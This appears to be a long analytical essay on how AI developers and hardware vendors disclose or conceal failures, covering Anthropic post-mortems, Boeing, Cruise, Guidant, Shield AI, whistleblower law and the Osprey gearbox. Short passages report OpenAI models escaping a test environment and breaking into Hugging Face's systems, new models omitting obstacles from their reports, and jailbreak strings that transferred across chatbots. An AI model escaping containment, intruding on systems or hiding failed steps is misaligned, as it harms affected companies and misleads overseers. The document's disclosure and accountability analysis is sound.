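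The notice didn't convey the scale of the first fault, which it described as affecting "a small percentage" of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. That may have been true on average, but InfoQ reports that the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If the fault struck requests at random, someone who sent ten in that hour had an 83% chance of being affected at least once (1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.83). Developers should therefore report the share of users affected as well as the share of requests.

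In 2026 Anthropic took longer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes:

- on 4 March it reduced how long the model thinks by default, to make it faster, and reversed this on 7 April;
- on 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, and fixed it on 10 April;
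- on 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic started looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March and explained the causes on 23 April. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses the company of silently degrading the product for seven weeks while users blamed themselves. That is too harsh about the first change, which Anthropic had explained in a message inside the product. It later added notices on startup, but most people still kept the default setting.

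The criticism is stronger for the second change. Since the bug lasted only for the rest of a session, users could probably have avoided it by starting a new one after a long break. Anthropic couldn't tell them this until it found the trigger, which took over a week because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its engineers. LeadDev argues that developers using the tool needed a signal during the incident. A short message in late March that other people were also reporting forgetfulness would have spared some of them from searching their own code for the fault.

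In the fourth case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whom to ask about the attack. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a test environment. Fortune (2026) reports that other AI executives demanded details, and that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the 38-page report, which was published on 26 August. The security company CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, took part in the investigation.

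SB 53 probably didn't require a report on this break-in, though it was serious. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so the only plausible trigger is the one for deceiving the developer, and lawyers could argue about whether the models had done that. Five weeks seems reasonable to me for a thorough report with outside investigators. But other companies running similar tests needed a sentence explaining how the models got out, and they needed it much sooner.

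Outsiders had noticed all four failures before the developer explained them, so each company had a strong reason to publish something. We therefore can't use post-mortems to learn how often developers stay quiet about faults nobody else has spotted. Post-mortems also aren't routine. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison quotes Anthropic as saying in 2025 that it doesn't typically share this much technical detail.

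### A fault disclosed at launch

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) is a better example because the company disclosed a weakness before customers could run into it. In two of its tests, the new models were less likely than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

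This information matters for the port's planning assistant. If the tide table doesn't load, the model may draft a route without it and present the plan as complete. The plan would look normal to the officer, much as the map did before the crash.

But OpenAI put the instructions in Codex, so a firm that uses the model in its own product has to write something similar and test whether it works there. The firm could also have ordinary software, instead of the model, check that every file has loaded and show the officer a red line if one hasn't. Its engineers will do this only if one of them reads the announcement and realises that it applies to tide tables. A customer can make this more likely by asking its supplier, each time the model changes, which known weaknesses it has tested for.

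### Who may tell an outsider

A company's leaders decide whether to publish a post-mortem, but employees also pass on findings in the course of their work. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how risky that can be, even when the company has invited the recipient.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

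The researchers give a different account. Korbak says the company told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three say in a letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also say they fear the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

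OpenAI didn't specify which information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can be doing his job and still send a file he shouldn't have. Records of a break-in may contain stolen passwords or another company's data, so a developer has good reason to control them.

The dispute does show that inviting an investigator doesn't settle what each employee may tell it. A developer could settle this at the start by naming the staff who can talk to the investigator directly, listing what they must remove from material before sharing it, and appointing someone to answer borderline questions within a day. The investigator should have a copy of these rules. Whistleblower laws may protect an employee who shares information outside this procedure, but few engineers will want to depend on winning a lawsuit.

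### Getting one report to everyone affected

Computer security has a routine for faults that outsiders find. The finder tells the maker privately, and they agree on a date for publication, often 90 days later. If several makers' products have the same fault, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can alert them all before anything becomes public. The makers then publish a fix and a numbered description, which anyone running the software can look up.

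Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed extending the coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities to AI in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). Their scheme would include faults that involve no attacker, such as a model that works badly for some groups of people. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, also proposes a standard form for reports, legal protection for researchers who follow good-faith rules, and a shared channel that would send each report to every developer and deployer it may concern.

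The shared channel matters because models from different companies often have the same weakness. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of odd characters that made those models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, less often, Claude. If the researchers had told only one developer, the others' customers would have remained exposed.

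In the port's case, the software firm would start the process when it noticed a route drafted without tide data. It would report the model version, the instructions it gave the model, the task, the number of attempts, and how many of them omitted the data. The developer would try to reproduce the failure, then warn other firms whose products have the model read files. Each firm would warn its customers. The developer can't reach the port directly, so the port's contract with the software firm should require the firm to forward any relevant notice within a day to a named person in operations.

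Pooling reports can also reveal faults that no single customer could establish. Suppose an old version of the model hides a missing file in 2% of cases and a new version in 5%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires nearly 600 cases for each version. The port drafts one plan a night, so even if the file went missing every night, it would need more than a year and a half to collect enough cases with the new version. A hundred customers who recorded their cases in the same way could collect enough in six nights.

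### What could go wrong with more disclosure

Misuse is the most serious worry about sharing failure findings. A report is dangerous if it includes the exact wording that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer should receive that wording, and customers should be told only that a safeguard has failed. But an attacker gains very little from knowing that a model may fail to mention a missing file.

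Developers who run a model on their own servers also have an advantage over drone makers, because they can often block an attack within hours and publish afterwards. They can't do this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall the copies, so a warning may be the only protection for people who use them, but it also alerts attackers to a weakness that will persist. I don't see a general answer. The decision whether to publish a warning probably has to depend on whether users can act on it.

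The volume of complaints is also a problem. If a developer had 500 million weekly users and one in every 100,000 complained, it would receive 5,000 complaints a week, nearly all about answers that somebody merely disliked. In March 2026, Anthropic struggled to tell complaints from normal variation in feedback. But it credits the people who sent specific, reproducible examples with ultimately making it possible to find the faults, which is an argument for a standard reporting form. A developer can limit the number of outgoing notices by using its account records to identify the customers affected.

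Anthropic's notice of 9 September 2025 is a fairly good answer to developers who may also object that they can't warn anyone about a fault they don't understand. In it, Anthropic gave models and dates for the faults it had found and said it was still investigating the rest. A developer could reasonably post a notice whenever it assigns engineers to investigate. If it posted one every time complaints rose, people would soon stop reading them.

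Such a notice will still be on a status page that the harbour officer has never seen. The developer could reach her more directly, because the assistant contacts the developer's servers every time it drafts a plan. The developer could attach a short, machine-readable warning to the reply, and the firm could show it to her above the route: "This model may not tell you if a file is missing. Check that tonight's tide table is included."

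## Cases in which vendors withheld failures, or are accused of it

A developer will attach a warning to its model's replies only if it is willing to admit the fault. Employees, investigators or prosecutors have accused Shield AI (a military drone), Boeing (an airliner), Cruise (a robotaxi) and Guidant (an implanted defibrillator) of keeping failures from people who needed to know about them. Shield AI denies the accusation, which remains unproven. The other three companies accepted criminal penalties.

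### Fifty lost drones or ten mishaps

The V-BAT is a nine-foot surveillance drone that takes off and lands on its tail, so it can fly from a small ship. Shield AI, a San Diego company, sells it for about $1 million. *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, a June 2026 Reuters investigation by Jeans (also carried by Carrier Management), described years of trouble with the drone. It cited two people with knowledge of the matter, who said that over 18 months, crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs that Shield AI managed itself. The company didn't comment on that figure, but said its customers had experienced only ten "operational mishaps" since early 2025.

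Both counts can be true because they cover different aircraft over roughly the same period, but it is unclear which count some flights belong in. Mathews (2025) reports in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* that Shield AI operates the drones for the customer under nearly all its US military contracts. If one of these drones crashes on a mission for the Marines, the company could call the crash a customer's mishap or leave it out of the ten.

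The word "mishap" is also ambiguous. Shield AI's *V-BAT* (2026), a post by the head of the V-BAT programme published three weeks after the investigation, defines a mishap as any event that requires repair, damages property or injures someone. The post says most V-BAT mishaps cause only minor damage. If the company used this definition for its customers' ten mishaps, some may have caused only scratches. The company gave no details of them.

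Neither count is a crash rate, but the company's total of 18,000 flight hours since 2019 allows a rough estimate. Even if Shield AI's own fleet had flown all those hours in the last 18 months, 50 losses would mean one every 360 hours, or about 280 per 100,000 hours. The real rate must be higher, unless the total leaves out test flights. In 2003 a Pentagon study put serious mishaps per 100,000 hours at 32 for the Predator, 55 for the Hunter and 334 for the Pioneer, a small drone that flew from ships. The V-BAT's losses would therefore have precedent. Test flights are supposed to expose faults, but a customer paying $1 million for each aircraft would still want to know what they were.

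The whistleblower, former product manager Jacob Miller, alleges that Shield AI falsified or removed data in its mishap reports, which it writes and reviews itself, to make the V-BAT look better. He says the company used the altered data to help win contracts with the US Navy's aviation command, Greece, Japan, Norway, Taiwan and Ukraine. He also alleges that it told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. Shield AI says his claims lack merit and that it will fight them. Ukraine declined to comment, and the other customers didn't respond to Reuters.

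Miller had a good view of the records because he sat on Shield AI's Mishap Review Board, according to Claims Journal. He alleges in his lawsuit that the company removed him after he complained about aircraft safety. He also has a personal stake, since he is suing over his dismissal. Brewer (2026), in *Shield AI Worker Alleges Data Fraud, 'Sexual Violence' By Exec*, dates the suit to 28 May. Reuters spoke to 21 former employees, executives and investors, so its account of the drone's problems doesn't depend on Miller alone, but its account of the altered reports comes from his complaint.

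The evidence is better for two injuries. In April 2024 a V-BAT tipped over during a test, and a US Navy serviceman who rushed to catch it lost the tips of three fingers in the propeller. Mathews obtained a summary of the Navy's investigation, which found that Shield AI's briefing packet lacked sufficient emergency instructions and that its tip-over training included no practical exercises. The company then added hands-on training and a warning near the propeller, and later a way to launch and land the aircraft without anyone holding it.

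eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers* repeats a claim that co-founder Brandon Tseng made in 2025, that the V-BAT had "a perfect record of no injuries when following trained procedures". An injury can hardly count against such a record if the company can attribute it to a breach of procedure. On 12 May 2026 a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official on a boat off Texas. Shield AI blamed "a violation of established safety procedures", but didn't identify the violation. Romania's defence ministry said it was too early to assign fault. UK Defence Journal notes that nobody had disclosed the injury publicly before Reuters did. Other V-BAT crews needed to know which procedure had failed, whoever was to blame.

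Outsiders could have noticed several warning signs. A V-BAT crash-landed on a runway at a NATO-led event in Portugal in September 2025. In February 2026 Shield AI announced a several-week pause in flights to investigate a run of crashes, one of which had burned more than 40 acres of Texas grassland. Buyers who saw these signs could have asked where every aircraft was, by serial number, since a company would find it much harder to explain a missing aircraft than to edit a mishap report. A buyer can then ask for the raw flight log of each lost aircraft. The Pentagon's 72-hour clause may not produce this information, partly because a V-BAT costs about as much as the clause's damage threshold.

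Other drone makers have been more open about crashes. When its Dark Merlin prototype crashed in April 2026, General Atomics announced the crash the same day and paused test flights (*Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026).

The accusations haven't stopped Shield AI's sales. *Poland buys V-BAT drones to boost Baltic Sea naval operations* (Adamowski, 2026) reported a new contract within three weeks. In July, Italy's aviation authority approved V-BAT flights over the sea by a local operator, according to *V-BAT achieves SORA SAIL III operational authorization* (Shield AI, 2026). The US Navy is putting $150 million into the company's planned X-BAT fighter, according to *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months* (Williams, 2026). A 2025 company presentation that Reuters reviewed said the X-BAT would use the V-BAT's flight controls. If those controls contributed to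 the crashes, the Navy needs the unedited reports before the new aircraft flies.

### The alert that didn't work on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft. Boeing had promised, as a standard feature, an "AOA Disagree" alert that would be shown to pilots when the sensors gave different readings. In 2017, within months of the first deliveries, its engineers found that the software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. According to Business Jet Traveler, the alert didn't work on about 80% of the fleet.

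According to Boeing's full statement (ASDNews, 2019), company experts reviewed the fault in the 737 MAX's disagree alert, decided that it didn't affect safety, and left the correction to the next planned software update. Senior leaders took no part in the review and didn't hear about the fault until after the first MAX crash, which killed all 189 people on Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Boeing also told the FAA only after that crash, according to AIN's *Boeing describes why Max did not carry disagree alert* (2019). A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

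Boeing argued that pilots didn't need the alert because their procedures relied on other instruments. A company safety board reached the same conclusion in December 2018. Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement* (2019) quotes Boeing denying that it had deactivated the alert, "intentionally or otherwise". The evidence fits an honest mistake that Boeing then misclassified.

Indonesia's investigators found that the missing alert had made it harder for mechanics to find the Lion Air aircraft's badly calibrated sensor. A different crew had flown the aircraft with that fault the night before the crash and landed safely. A working alert would have given them something specific to write in the log. Boeing's review had apparently considered whether pilots needed the alert to fly, but not who else used it. A drone vendor could make the same mistake if it dismissed a missing position warning because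 the officer can look out of the window.

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing the alert as available only with the optional display. This was accurate, but an airline could easily have concluded that Boeing had designed the alert that way. Boeing would have prevented this misunderstanding by adding that the alert was supposed to work on every MAX and that it was correcting the software.

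The better-known omission concerns MCAS, software that pushed the MAX's nose down when it calculated that the angle of attack was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes a faulty sensor made it push the nose down repeatedly. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS before the Lion Air crash.

Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure used internal emails to trace how Boeing came to leave MCAS out of the crew manual (inquiry introduced in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). In 2013 an employee noted that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after the programme's leaders approved a redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to omit it from the manual. Boeing described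 MCAS as operating far outside normal flight, and the FAA granted the request.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't share this with the FAA, airlines or pilots. According to Business Jet Traveler, the company had no duty to share it, although federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

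Boeing replied that its employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS many times and had described it as new. The committee accepts that the company did not hide the system from regulators or from some airlines. But in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how widely MCAS could operate. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

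A careful airline could have found clues in public documents. Brazil's regulator listed MCAS among the differences that pilots had to learn, and the crew manual's glossary included the abbreviation without explaining the system. An airline could have asked about either, and could also have asked Boeing to demonstrate every promised alert before delivery. Feeding the aircraft two conflicting sensor readings would have revealed the missing alert in minutes.

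### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about twenty feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging before they met regulators the next day. They planned to play the video without describing what it showed. In some meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise also left it out of its written crash reports to NHTSA.

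The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive the officials in those meetings. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and two days later the company stopped driverless trips everywhere. Until then, its cars in other cities ran with the same fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, so the risk in the three weeks before the company stopped was small. Fire crews could still have used a short warning that a car might move with someone underneath it after a collision.

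Reporters had a clue, because the video Cruise showed them ended before the dragging. An investigator could also have measured the distance from the point of impact to where the car came to rest. A buyer or city that receives crash footage should ask for a recording that runs from at least thirty seconds before the impact until someone disables the car.

Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 as a criminal fine. It also entered a three-year agreement to cooperate with prosecutors and improve its safety compliance. These payments came to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the company.

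### Guidant's silent fix

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and gives it an electric shock if its rhythm becomes life-threatening. In 2002 Guidant learned that insulation in one of its models, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, could deteriorate and cause a short circuit. The device might then destroy itself as it tried to deliver a shock. Guidant changed the design that year but didn't tell doctors about the defect in older units. It also kept selling some units it had already made with the old design.

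Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student, died in March 2005 after his device, one of these older units, short-circuited. His doctors, Barry Maron and Robert Hauser, urged Guidant to warn other doctors. The company refused at first, and sent a letter only in May, when *The New York Times* was about to publish the story. By then Guidant knew of about 25 failures among some 26,000 devices.

Guidant made the serious argument that the fault was rare and that a warning could lead patients into needless surgery. In 2006 Paul Gould, Andrew Krahn and colleagues studied 533 Canadian patients who had defibrillators replaced because of safety warnings. Almost 6% had complications that required another operation, and two died. At that death rate, replacing all 26,000 devices would have killed about 100 people (26,000 × 2 ÷ 533 ≈ 98). That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two deaths.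 Guidant's count of 25 failures was also probably too low, because doctors don't always examine the device after a patient dies.

But doctors could have used the information without replacing every device. A patient whose heart had often needed a shock had more reason to accept surgery than a patient who had never needed a shock. Guidant's argument also did not justify selling the remaining old units, since a new patient could have received the corrected version in the same operation.

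Guidant pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours. It had falsely told the FDA that the change to the Prizm did not affect safety, and had not promptly reported a correction it made to another line of defibrillators. In January 2011 a judge imposed more than $296 million in fines and forfeiture, and three years' probation.

The corrected devices had the same model number as the old ones, so doctors couldn't use it to tell them apart. Hauser found reports of similar failures by searching the FDA's public database. A hospital can also ask each supplier for a list of design changes, with the reason for each change and the first serial number it applies to. A port could ask its drone vendor for the same list, with software versions in place of serial numbers. If an entry reads "improved navigation over water", the officer should ask how the old version behaved.

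### Why companies stay silent

A vendor can lose sales when a failure becomes known, as Shield AI did after the 2024 injury. The company stopped V-BAT flights for two weeks during the investigation, as a safety system requires, including flights of aircraft already in service. Customers put off purchases. Shield AI's 2025 revenue was $300 million, $100 million below its target, and the company blames the accident for the shortfall. CFO Dive reports that the accident also delayed the company's profitability.

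Boeing had a financial reason to keep pilots' training short. According to AirInsight, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, which put at least $150 million at stake. Managers also felt pressure to meet production deadlines. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* quotes Representative Rick Larsen saying that senior management had put countdown clocks in conference rooms.

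Suppose disclosing a failure would cost a company $100 million in sales. Fines the size of Cruise's would not deter it from concealing the failure, even if it were certain to pay them. A fine the size of Guidant's, $296 million, would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was above about one in three (100 ÷ 296 ≈ 0.34). Nobody knows the real chance, because successful concealment can't be counted. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, lost permits and the possibility that the fault will kill more people, all of which favour disclosure.

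The $100 million may also overstate the cost of honesty. Ryan Tseng, who ran Shield AI at the time, says purchasing returned to normal long ago, so some of those sales were probably only delayed. But a company worried about next quarter's revenue may still treat a delay as a serious loss.

Buyers can change the vendor's incentive to report faults. If the port cancels its order whenever the vendor reports a fault, the vendor will learn to report fewer. The contract could promise that a fault reported within three days won't count against the vendor at renewal, and charge the vendor a large fee for any fault the port finds itself. The port should keep its right to stop flying in either case.

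These pressures can influence honest people too. An engineer who has to classify a failure as either "safety issue" or "next planned update" may sincerely choose the second when the first would stop deliveries. A reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on the delivery date could check those decisions.

### Protection for people who speak up

Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code protects employees of defence contractors who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of gross mismanagement or waste, a violation of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee whose employer punishes her for such a disclosure has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. She can generally go to court if the Pentagon denies relief or hasn't acted within 210 days.

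The protection depends on whom an engineer tells. The law lists Congress, inspectors general, officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, courts, and managers at her own company who are responsible for investigating misconduct. The list doesn't include drone pilots or journalists. An engineer who phones a unit to warn it about calm water may prevent a crash and still have no claim under this law if her employer fires her. She would be safer first telling an official who oversees the contract and asking the official to call the unit.

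In 2026, a court in Hawaii allowed a former employee's retaliation claim against BAE Systems to go ahead, partly because he had first complained to the inspector general, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). He said the company had fired him for reporting that a manager improperly sold its equipment. An executive at the medical company Olympus lost a case that year under the equivalent law for civilian contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Olympus Defeats Retaliation Suit by VA Contracts Whistleblower* (2026) reports that the judge found he hadn't shown a reasonable belief in gross mismanagement. A general complaint about safety culture may not qualify for protection, so an engineer is safer reporting a specific danger, such as "three aircraft lost control after losing satellite positioning".

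Miller took his complaint to the Labor Department, whose judges hear cases under several other whistleblower laws. Some of these laws have much shorter deadlines, such as 90 days for the one on aviation safety. If a vendor used false crash records to win a federal contract, an insider can also sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, and usually receives 15–30% of the money recovered.

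Employees of AI companies have narrower protection when they raise safety concerns. California's SB 53 mainly covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a violation of the law or a specific danger arising from what the law counts as a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reports a problem monthly updates. These provisions would probably not help an engineer who discovers that a model's output hides the fact that tide tables are missing.

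Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, filed a lawsuit in June 2026 that relies on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. The law protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, including to their own managers. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok. According to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary, he lost his job in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders. The court will have to decide whether those findings caused his dismissal and whether they concerned something illegal, since a dangerous model may break no law.

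Neither California law lists outside evaluators among the people staff can safely tell, which matters in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers. A customer can partly fill this gap with a contract in which the vendor promises not to punish any employee who reports a suspected hazard to the customer's named safety contact. The customer could enforce that promise even if the employee could not.

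### How far penalties changed conduct

Prosecutors and regulators usually act years after the people at risk needed the information.

| Company | Penalty | Time from the concealment to the final penalty | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | $243.6 million criminal fine, within a $2.5 billion settlement in 2021 | About four years | Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, at a cost to Boeing of roughly $20 billion |
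| Cruise | $2.1 million in three penalties in 2024 | 13 months | It lost its permits and chief executive, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis |
| Guidant | More than $296 million in 2011 | Almost nine years | It agreed to pay patients about $240 million |

Guidant's shareholders largely avoided the financial consequences of the defects. Johnson & Johnson agreed in 2004 to buy the company for $25.4 billion, then cut its offer after the defects became public. Boston Scientific outbid it, bought Guidant for about $27 billion in 2006, and paid the fine five years later.

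Guidant's case made the industry more open. In 2006 the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body for heart specialists, recommended ways for makers to monitor their devices and communicate failures. The main manufacturers now publish regular reports on how each model performs, so doctors no longer have to rely entirely on a company's decision to write to them.

Guidant's rival St. Jude Medical later faced very similar accusations. The US Justice Department alleged that St. Jude knew by 2013 that batteries in some of its defibrillators could run down early. In 2014 the company asked the FDA to approve a design change but allegedly failed to disclose serious injuries and a death, and it kept distributing older units. It paid $27 million in 2021, less than a tenth of Guidant's penalty, to settle the claims without any finding of liability.

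In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement with the department by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing disputed this. The department later agreed not to prosecute in return for a further $1.1 billion in payments and investment, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

The MAX crashes led to a more lasting change in the law. Boeing had been free to withhold the ten-second simulator result. In December 2020, Congress required makers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that can act without a pilot's command, and to report new findings that would materially change what they have already submitted. A similar clause in a drone contract could require the vendor to disclose every test in which a trained operator failed to take control in time.

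## How warnings stop inside the organisation that bought the system

The people who use a product may not hear of a hazard until years after the vendor reports it in writing. The fullest public record of such a delay concerns the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like a plane. One program office under the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, manages the Osprey for the Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy, which all fly it. The Osprey has pilots on board, but warnings about a military drone have to pass through the same kind of office.

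### What the program office knew about the gears

Each of the Osprey's two rotors gets its power through a gearbox whose main gears are made of a steel alloy called X-53. The steel sometimes contains inclusions, specks of foreign material that inspectors can't detect, and cracks can start there. The Air Current, an aviation news site that reviewed internal documents, reports that NAVAIR and the makers, Bell and Boeing, had known about inclusions since 2011. In the decade before the fatal crash of November 2023, inclusions caused ten failures in flight, and all ten aircraft landed safely.

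The makers sent the program office a formal risk assessment in 2014, and Bell's engineers prepared others in 2020 and 2022. The 2014 and 2020 assessments rated the risk as "serious", because a broken gear could destroy the aircraft and this was expected to happen at some point in the fleet's service life. Under Pentagon guidance, representatives of an aircraft's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious risk. When an investigator later asked whether the Air Force had agreed to these two, the program office's head of safety didn't know of any such agreement and said, "Those risks were not processed."

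NAVAIR treated the 2014 assessment as a dispute with a supplier. *Flaw in Osprey Gears Was Known a Decade Prior* (2024), a Military.com article based on a leaked safety report, says the command withheld payments, hoping the contractor would correct the alloy. Inclusions kept causing failures. Withholding money did nothing for crews already flying with the gears, though it may be a sensible way to put pressure on a supplier. The investigators didn't establish why the office took no further action.

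Air Force investigators also concluded that the assessment didn't adequately cover the high-speed gears, one of which broke in 2023. Bell's engineers had to guess how often a cracked gear would lead to a crash, and in 2014 they settled on half the time. They assumed that in the other half, the gear would shed metal chips, an alert would appear in the cockpit and the pilot would land in time. Pilots had never seen this estimate, and if they didn't react to chips that way, the estimated crash rate would double.

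### Forty-nine minutes of alerts

On 29 November 2023 an Air Force Osprey with the call sign Gundam 22 crashed during an exercise off southern Japan. Its gearbox had detectors that caught metal chips in the oil and burned off the smallest ones with an electric current. Each successful burn produced an advisory message. If a chip wouldn't burn off, the crew got a more serious caution. The table combines the timeline in the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* with the landing rules before and after the crash.

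| Minutes before the gearbox failed | Alert | Rule at the time | Rule after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | First chip burned off | No immediate action | Land as soon as practical |
| 48½ | Second chip burned off | No immediate action | Land as soon as possible |
| 36 | Third chip burned off | Land as soon as practical | Land as soon as possible |
| 18 | Chips caution | Land as soon as possible | Land as soon as possible |

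"As soon as practical" left the pilot free to decide where and when to land. At the third advisory he was about ten miles from a suitable airfield, but he continued towards Okinawa, 300 nautical miles away over open water. He told his crew about an earlier flight on which one tiny piece of metal had caused more than 100 such messages. After the caution he turned towards an airport about 60 miles away, although three closer islands had a runway or helipads. Three minutes before the end of the flight, so much metal had collected on the detector that it stopped working. The pilot took this to mean the detector had been faulty all along, and said he was less worried. The gearbox then failed on the approach, and all eight people on board died.

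The accident board found that the pilot's decisions were a cause of the crash, and he did pass up chances to land. But most chip alerts were harmless, or at least not urgent. According to The Air Current, the fleet had recorded more than 600 chips cautions since 2005, and about 40% of them led mechanics to remove the gearbox. Between 2019 and 2023, inclusions accounted for only 2% of the removals prompted by chips. Multiplying the two percentages gives roughly one caution in 125, though they cover different periods. Few pilots could learn about a danger that rare from experience, so they needed somebody to tell them what the engineers knew.

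The board also blamed the program office. It found that the results of gearbox safety assessments "were not always communicated to the military services", and that training on how to react to gearbox alerts had not changed. In the board president's opinion, these failings substantially contributed to the crash. Nobody can know whether the pilot would have landed if he had read the assessments, but under the stricter rules, the instruction to land as soon as possible would have applied more than 48 minutes before the gearbox failed.

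Another warning was in the data from the aircraft's monitoring system, which began recording vibrations five minutes before the first alert. The crew couldn't see this data in flight, and ground staff had to download it afterwards.

In June 2024 the head of NAVAIR, Vice Admiral Carl Chebi, told Congress that the programme had "never seen" such a failure. This was true of the gear that broke, but seven gears in the neighbouring part of the gearbox, made from the same alloy, had already failed because of confirmed or suspected inclusions.

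### What happened when the next warning got through

An inclusion broke another Osprey gear over New Mexico on 20 November 2024. Within four weeks NAVAIR had a new risk assessment, which it shared with the operators. Commanders in all three services signed to acknowledge it. The assessment put the risk at up to 7.45 catastrophic failures per million flight hours, about 75 times the usual limit for military aircraft. The three services paused Osprey flights for part of December. When flights resumed, NAVAIR placed extra restrictions on aircraft with newer gearboxes, because most of these failures happen early in a gear's life.

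The New Mexico crew was already flying under the stricter rules that followed the Japan crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage* reports that they decided to land within 13 seconds and came down in a cattle pasture without serious injuries. Investigators partly credited the squadron's greater awareness of risk and its emphasis on landing. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the new rules on chips, because this gear broke without producing any chip alerts and the aircraft was only a few hundred feet up. But the investigators also found that the accidents and repeated changes to how they flew had put crews under stress.

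Crews will need the warning for years. NAVAIR expects a cleaner version of the alloy to cut these failures by 85%, which would still leave about 1.1 per million flight hours (7.45 × 0.15). The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025) gives 2033 as the Navy's target for fitting the new gears across the fleet.

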